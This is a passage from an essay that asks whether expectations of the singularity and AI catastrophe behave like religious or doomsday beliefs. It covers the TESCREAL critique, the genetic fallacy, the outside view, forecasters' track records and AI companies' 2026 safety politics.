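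In a December 2023 essay for Scientific American, Stross traced those fictions to the American magazines of Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell and to Russian Cosmism, a movement that grew out of Fyodorov's speculations after 1917. By then he had adopted the acronym TESCREAL, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for seven movements they treat as one bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). When AFP interviewed Stross for *Accelerando*'s twentieth anniversary, he said TESCREAL was what you get when bright, technically minded "former Christians" set out to "reinvent religion". He was also writing a story about holy wars over who will make the rules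 in an upload heaven that does not yet exist.

Gebru and Torres give the bundle a different ancestry. In a 2024 paper, summarized in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that the outlook behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people survive among the builders, who use talk of "safety" to escape accountability. One documented link is Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and outspoken eugenicist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

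In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres also compares the singularity to the Rapture, and visions of an AI apocalypse to the last judgement. After leaving evangelical Christianity, Torres found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". The philosopher Seth Lazar objected in the same article that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores the many strands in the history of AI that do not fit it. The "C" in TESCREAL is also used in two ways: Religion News Service illustrates it with the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who imagines people merging with technology, whereas Stross uses it for Fyodorov's heirs.

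Writers disagree about Fyodorov's influence. One LessWrong reader replied to the Stuttgart talk that, as far as they knew, no evidence connected Russian Cosmism with the American transhumanism of the 1990s. On this account, the two evolved in parallel. A critic of transhumanism writing in The New Atlantis in 2011 was also wary of claiming any influence, but found the likeness interesting. Genovese, however, holds in a chapter on "dark cosmism" that Fyodorov's ideas drive much of present-day technological capitalism, and New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* credits him with spurring both the space race and Silicon Valley's quest to end ageing. Likeness alone can't establish descent; a historian would need to find a chain of readers leading to an Extropian who had read Fyodorov or somebody who had learned from him.

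The belief's more recent ancestry is easier to trace. Stross had taken part in the Extropians' online discussions since the early 1990s, and he believes that Kurzweil "strip-mined" those discussions for his books. Stross's remark about former Christians is weaker. It describes Torres well, but Eliezer Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family.

### The genetic fallacy

Even if Stross is right that belief in the singularity descends from Fyodorov and from Christianity, rejecting it for that reason would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from. LessWrong readers who discussed the Fyodorov post in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* parodied this reasoning. One wrote that Pythagoras was a vegetarian and asked whether all geometers must therefore be vegetarians. Another traced the Enlightenment to the Reformation and the Reformation to Martin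 Luther, who hated Jews, and concluded that anyone who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment is an antisemite.

A comment under the New Atlantis post, signed J. Hughes, said that Russian religious ideas seem to have inspired parts of transfinite mathematics, the theory of infinite numbers, as well as transhumanism. A mathematician may have had mystical reasons for seeking a theorem, but anyone can check the proof without sharing those reasons.

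The Bringsjords charge that singularitarians believe on faith alone. One LessWrong reader replied that most singularitarians think they need evidence and that they have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong".

In 2011, Stross only asked whether the belief's ancestry mattered, so he did not commit the fallacy. He came closer in Scientific American, where he called TESCREAL "essentially a theological program" that would make its high priests rich. That accusation is about motives, and even if it is true of every billionaire he names, it doesn't settle what AI will be able to do.

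Torres's position shows that calling a belief religious does little to settle whether it is true. Torres regards the people who fear AI and the people who want to accelerate it as rival sects of one faith, but also thinks that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would end with our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". A critic can therefore consider Yudkowsky a member of a secular religion and still agree with him that building AGI would be ruinous. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, argued in Asterisk that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". In Brennan's view, whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everybody within thirty years.

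### When origins do matter

A belief's origins matter when they, rather than evidence, explain why people hold it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but its reading is not evidence of the temperature. Similarly, if people would expect the singularity whether or not it was coming, because they fear death or because their culture has taught them to expect an end, their expectation is not evidence for or against it.

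Doubts about a belief's origins matter most when the belief goes further than the arguments for it. Kurzweil's longing for his dead father is a reason to distrust his certainty that a simulation would give his father back, but it has no bearing on his figures for the speed of computers. Agreement among a thousand clever people is also weaker evidence if they took the idea from the same few books and mailing lists than if they reached it independently. Such doubts matter less for Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, because a reader can examine each step without trusting Good. Sceptics' views have origins too, and a person might doubt that machines can think because of a Christian upbringing in which only human beings had souls.

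One LessWrong reader suggested a narrower condition, under which Fyodorov's religion would be relevant if modern transhumanists still shared some mistaken belief of his other than transhumanism itself. The critic would then have to identify that belief and show that it was mistaken.

Philosophers had a similar dispute about the idea of progress. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith argued that modern faith in progress, including Marx's, was the Christian hope of salvation in secular form. Christians expected history to reach a fulfilment because God had promised it. Anyone who gives up the promise but still expects the fulfilment needs another reason to expect it. Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that this made modern ideas look as if they had been stolen from Christianity. He said eschatology concerns an event that breaks into history from outside,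 whereas believers in progress expect a process already under way to continue. He thought modern thinkers had inherited Christianity's questions, such as what history as a whole means, and had gone wrong by trying to answer them all.

The intelligence explosion belongs with ideas of progress by Blumenberg's test, because it would grow out of the ordinary work of engineers, even if it happened abruptly. Löwith's demand for another reason to believe in it is still fair, and Good's mechanism is an attempt to provide one. Kurzweil's picture of a universe that becomes one enormous mind is harder to defend in this way, because it answers the kind of question that Blumenberg thought people should have stopped asking.

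### The outside view

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used the likeness to religion to warn against trusting a persuasive argument too far. In *Superintelligence*, his 2016 talk in Zagreb, he asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". Someone who takes the inside view questions the visitors about their reasons and may be utterly convinced after an hour. The outside view is to notice the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and conclude that the visitors belong to a cult.

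Taking the outside view means judging a claim by the track record of similar claims rather than by its own arguments. Cegłowski had personal reasons for preferring it. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night through Vermont, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read one crackpot history after another and believed each until he read the rebuttal. Alexander noticed that the histories contradicted each other and decided he could not trust his own sense of being convinced.

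Cegłowski also argued on the inside view. He granted that thinking machines are possible in principle and that nothing caps intelligence at the human level. But he doubted that a clever machine would want to improve itself, since the cleverest person he had ever met lay around playing World of Warcraft. He also argued that a surgeon could not become a genius by operating on the part of the brain that is good at surgery. AI systems of the time owed their success to huge amounts of data, and he saw nowhere to improve them "short of retraining on even more data". This last objection does not rule out an AI that helps to design and train its successor. Such an AI does not need to operate on itself, and Good's argument requires only a series of better machines.

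Matthew Graves replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He read the talk as a call to be sceptical of the usual assumptions about AI risk and doubly sceptical of the extreme-sounding claims and policies that seem to follow. He discussed the talk's broader implications first, then whether the core idea was right, in detail, and finally the structure of such discussions. Keeping these apart is sensible, because a listener can use a track record to decide how much evidence to ask for but still has to look at the evidence.

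An example with invented numbers shows how the two views combine. Suppose that one in every thousand groups that announced the end or transformation of the world was right. Before hearing any arguments, a listener should give the next such group odds of 1 to 999. Then evidence turns up that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The listener multiplies the odds by 100, which makes them 100 to 999, a probability of 100/1,099, or about 9 percent. The claim is still probably false, but it is about ninety times more likely than it was before the evidence.

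Much of what impresses people about such a group doesn't affect these odds. Mistaken movements also attract clever converts, write long books and feel a sense of mission. If a group would do these things equally often whether it was right or wrong, the odds stay the same. If robes were twice as common among groups that were wrong, they would halve the odds to 50 to 999, a probability of just under 5 percent. But if the listener arrived at 1 to 999 by counting groups in robes, that figure already accounts for the robes, and lowering the odds again would count them twice.

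The answer depends heavily on which claims count as similar. Suppose we compare the belief with technical experts' warnings about their own technology, and one such warning in a hundred proves right. The odds then start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises the probability to just over 50 percent. Cegłowski opened his talk with an example from 1945, when the physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They settled this apocalyptic worry by calculation, and Cegłowski pointed out that they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has an equally good theory of machine intelligence, which is a reason to distrust both confident forecasts of disaster and confident reassurance.

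Even a low probability may matter to someone who multiplies it by the number of people who might ever live. Cegłowski complained about this reasoning in a part of his talk quoted by Boing Boing (2016). If trillions of future beings are at stake, he said, then superintelligence outweighs malaria, war and global warming, and it is "not rational to work on any other problem". Brennan replies that the people who worry about AI do not generally rely on tiny probabilities. They expect dangerous AI well before 2100, and hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. For most of them, then, the dispute is still about how likely dangerous AI is.

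Past failed predictions are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so survivors will always find that every such prediction has failed, however great the danger was. The record does show that people have often announced the end of the world on very weak grounds.

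## Do people who expect superintelligence behave like a doomsday movement?

People who expect superintelligence have publicly predicted dates, revised them and made demands, so their conduct can be compared with that of a doomsday movement. Five habits would support the comparison: setting dates within one's own lifetime, moving the dates when predictions fail, ignoring evidence, waiting passively for the end, and deferring to prophets.

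The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, treated habits like these as biases and described four of them in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Utopian optimists think history is bound to turn out wonderfully, and apocalyptic pessimists think it is bound to end in ruin. Fatalists believe nothing anyone does can change the outcome. Messianists believe one person, group or project has a unique role in securing the outcome. Hughes thought a danger could be real even when people showed these biases about it. Dread was a reasonable response to the Cuban missile crisis, and fatalism would be accurate if a gamma-ray burst were about to hit the Earth.

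He also thought that apocalyptic fear could do some good. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would read 2000 as 1900, and that power plants and air traffic control might fail. Some Christians saw a sign of the end times, and some secular people bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new systems. 1 January 2000 passed quietly, as it would have if the repairs had worked or if the danger had been exaggerated. Many analysts think the repairs prevented serious failures, though economists still argue about whether so much spending was necessary.

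### Dates within a lifetime

Someone who hopes to be rescued from death has an obvious motive for expecting the rescue soon. In a 1993 talk, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, compared the dates when colleagues who wanted to upload their minds expected the technology to arrive with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, tells this story in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He named the point after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, and defined it as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His Maes-Garreau law states that favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall before that point.

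Kelly's own chart of singularity forecasts gives the law little support. Only half of the forecasts fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming everyone lives to 100.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people expect AI at about the time they expect to die. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. In 55 cases, he and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy and compare the expected year of death with the year predicted for AI. Under the heading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", they reported that only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 percent, came within five years of the predictor's expected death. If predictions were scattered evenly over fifty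 years, about a fifth would land in a ten-year window by chance.

The correlation between age and predicted waiting time supports the same conclusion. If everyone predicted AI for the year of their own death, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, and the correlation would be close to −1. AI Impacts, in *The Maes-Garreau Law*, reports a correlation of −0.017 for this database, which is practically no relationship.

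These results don't refute Maes's observation, because she looked at people who hoped to be uploaded, while the database includes many who had no such hope. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, and some people do live that long. The law may describe him and some of his admirers, but it doesn't describe AI forecasters in general.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. That is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but far enough away that the predictor is unlikely to be proved wrong before retiring.

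Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts and laypeople made much the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they had read it as recording whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good therefore appeared in both groups. The error does not affect the test of lifespans. When Armstrong reanalysed the predictions with better categories, 54 percent of those by researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' commitment to the goal may have influenced their forecasts, or they may have entered the field because they already thought AGI was near.

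### Dates that came due

In 2006 the computer scientist Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", which put the singularity at approximately 2016. The New Atlantis (2009) reported him saying that seven years were left, with the caveat that his estimate had been ten years "if we really tried". *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* (Felton, 2024) reports that by March 2024 Goertzel had moved the date to 2029. An account of his work, *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, attributes the missed date to humanity not having really tried.

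Goertzel came close to behaving like a preacher who sets dates. In his defence, he said in advance that his prediction depended on people trying hard enough. But he didn't say how much effort would be enough, so a missed date can't refute him.

Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, despite a poor record on predictions for earlier years. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 people scored his 105 predictions for that year and judged more than half to be strongly wrong, a considerably worse result than for his 2009 predictions. Keeping the date does not support the charge that believers keep postponing the end. It may better support the charge that they ignore their mistakes, since his excessive optimism about 2019 gave him good reason to reconsider 2029. However, that date is still three years away, and recent progress makes it look much less eccentric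 than it did in 2020.

Sceptics made forecasts too. In 2011 Stross, who thought nobody needed a humanlike AI, predicted that AI would set off no exponential takeoff, fast or slow. His forecast has looked much weaker since November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight that nobody can schedule.

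An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, so a great proof does not yet amount to one. Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its research. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

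Both accounts can be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI may do a large share of the work without increasing the overall pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been promoting his company. Goertzel's predicted date was wrong, but Kurzweil's could still prove right. Stross was wrong about how little people would want from AI, but the evidence does not yet show whether he was wrong about a takeoff.

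Some people avoid the problem of dates by saying that the event is already here. Hughes gives the example of John Humphrey Noyes, founder of the Oneida Community in New York State, who taught that the Second Coming had happened in 70 AD and that believers should live as if in heaven, without monogamy or private property. Sam Altman's remark that "we are now in the singularity" is similar in one respect: if the singularity has no decisive tipping point, no future event can prove him wrong. In a related criticism, Kevin Kelly told Gilman that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before liftoff, so the singularity can always seem about to happen. He thinks people can recognize a singularity only in retrospect, as with the invention of language. This is a good objection to vague claims about a singularity, but Vernor Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030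 can still be proved wrong.

### When prophecy fails

Many people expect believers to become more fervent after a failed prophecy. This idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin said she had received a message that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began to seek it eagerly. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs and possessions for a prophecy could ease the discomfort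 by persuading others that it had been true in some way.

Thomas Kelly disputed almost all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using recently opened archives. He found that the group had looked for converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered with the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the climax of the story. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it.

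Some movements do outlive their prophecies. Hughes points to the Seventh-day Adventists and the Jehovah's Witnesses, who grew out of nineteenth-century date-setting and still flourish. But the most famous evidence that failed prophecies strengthen belief is no longer reliable, so critics can't assume that singularitarians will respond that way. Festinger's theory would also be hard to apply to them, because it requires a prediction so specific that believers have to recognize its failure. "Ten years if we really tried" is much vaguer than a prediction of a flood on a particular day.

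A more direct test is whether people change their forecasts when they learn something. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did so on 13 November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Now he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid advance in mathematics. Two weeks later he published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

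Patel gave a reason that other people could examine, then gave a platform to someone whose forecast differed from his by a decade. That is unlike a sect that punishes doubt. His revision is only a partial test, though, because exciting news made him expect an exciting event sooner. A better test would be whether forecasters push their dates back after a disappointing year, before the old dates have passed.

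### Waiting or acting

The behaviour that looks most religious comes from the fringes. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its members to message friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. One suggested message promised a nanobot revolution and a technological utopia. The organizers treated 2045 as a deadline and said that greater awareness would bring the singularity sooner. A LessWrong user cited this as proof that some singularity enthusiasts were acting in a very religious way. Another was more disturbed by people who used the singularity as an excuse to slack off, saying "The Singularity is my retirement plan". Both criticisms came from inside the movement, as did Anders Sandberg's 1996 warning about passivity.

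Hughes considered contempt for politics a common symptom of all four biases. Utopians see no need for politics, fatalists see no use in it, and messianists want approval for their own mission more than popular support for a policy. In 2012 he was puzzled that so few people who feared a robot apocalypse did more than give a few dollars to research. Expecting the end does not have to make people indifferent. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a psychological study which found that what people believe about the end affects whether they want to prevent global threats or ignore them.

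By 2026, people who feared AI were deeply involved in politics. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, a delay that a fatalist would have no reason to request.

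Some fatalism remains among leaders of the AI industry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Gilman that the head of one AI company expected no government action until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and thought such a disaster was the best available outcome.

People can also act on the wrong threat. Hughes argued that fear of bioterrorism had drawn American money away from natural epidemics, which were more likely and more deadly. Solnit reports a similar complaint from climate campaigners, who say people should look at the damage data centres already do before worrying about what AI might do later. Amazon, for instance, is backing a gas plant in Texas with permits for 7.65 gigawatts, to power a planned AI campus. The campaigners have a serious argument about priorities, though a government could regulate power plants and dangerous models at the same time.

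### Prophets and percentages

Gilman thinks the heads of AI companies see their work in "literally messianic terms", which flatters them by casting them as prophets. He borrows a phrase from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the final judgement of history by worldly means. Gilman applies the phrase to a small caste of initiates who believe they are overseeing a technical process that will soon deliver this judgement.

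He also complains about the initiates' numbers, and agrees with the writer Denise Hearn that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction this decade seems invented. Nobody has a record of past extinctions or a tested theory from which to calculate such a figure. A percentage can make a hunch look like a measurement, and listeners may accept it because of who said it. Amodei's 25 percent has no firmer basis, and it refers to a much vaguer event, that things go "really, really badly".

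A guess can still be useful if it is honest. "More than ten percent" is more informative than "quite possible", and anyone who believes it should accept large sacrifices to reduce the risk. It is sensible to ask forecasters what evidence would raise or lower their number, because those who can't answer are asking for deference.

Members of a doomsday movement would also be expected to turn on deserters. Hughes notes that millennial groups often consider apostates more dangerous than open enemies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another senior researcher there, backed him. Marks said that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed. Both spoke for themselves and kept their jobs. Coxon still believed in the danger, and he left because he took it more seriously than the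 company did. His case shows that employees can criticize their leaders, but it doesn't show how the group treats someone who stops believing in the danger.

### Building what one fears

Coxon's resignation raised the question of why people at these companies build AI if they think it might kill everyone. One answer is that they don't really think so. Solnit reports that some people took the resignation for a publicity stunt, since people find power exciting, even the power to destroy. Coxon denied this, saying that executives express their fear in private and soften their language for the press, which is the reverse of what a marketing campaign would require. Outsiders can't check what he heard in private, but Hubinger's and Marks's statements make his account more credible.

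Marks answered that competition forces them to continue, a situation he called a "security dilemma". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if a careless rival leads the race, 10 percent if the company itself leads, and 2 percent if everyone slows down. It will prefer leading to dropping out, and it will prefer a general slowdown to either. It can therefore build the technology and ask for laws against building it too fast without contradicting itself.

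The reasoning has two weak points. Every company can reason the same way about its rivals, and they can't all be the safest. Each company that joins may also make the others hurry, which would raise the risk for everybody. The messianic bias Hughes describes fits the AI companies uncomfortably well. Gilman observes that each seems sure only that the technology is safer in its own hands.

One way to judge their sincerity is by what they will give up. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei opposes a general pause, and safety advocates thought a bill his company had circulated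 in Congress was weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use the law to protect established companies. A company might ask for rules either to hold back its competitors or because it is frightened of its own product, but if it is frightened, it should also be willing to accept rules that would make it lose its lead.
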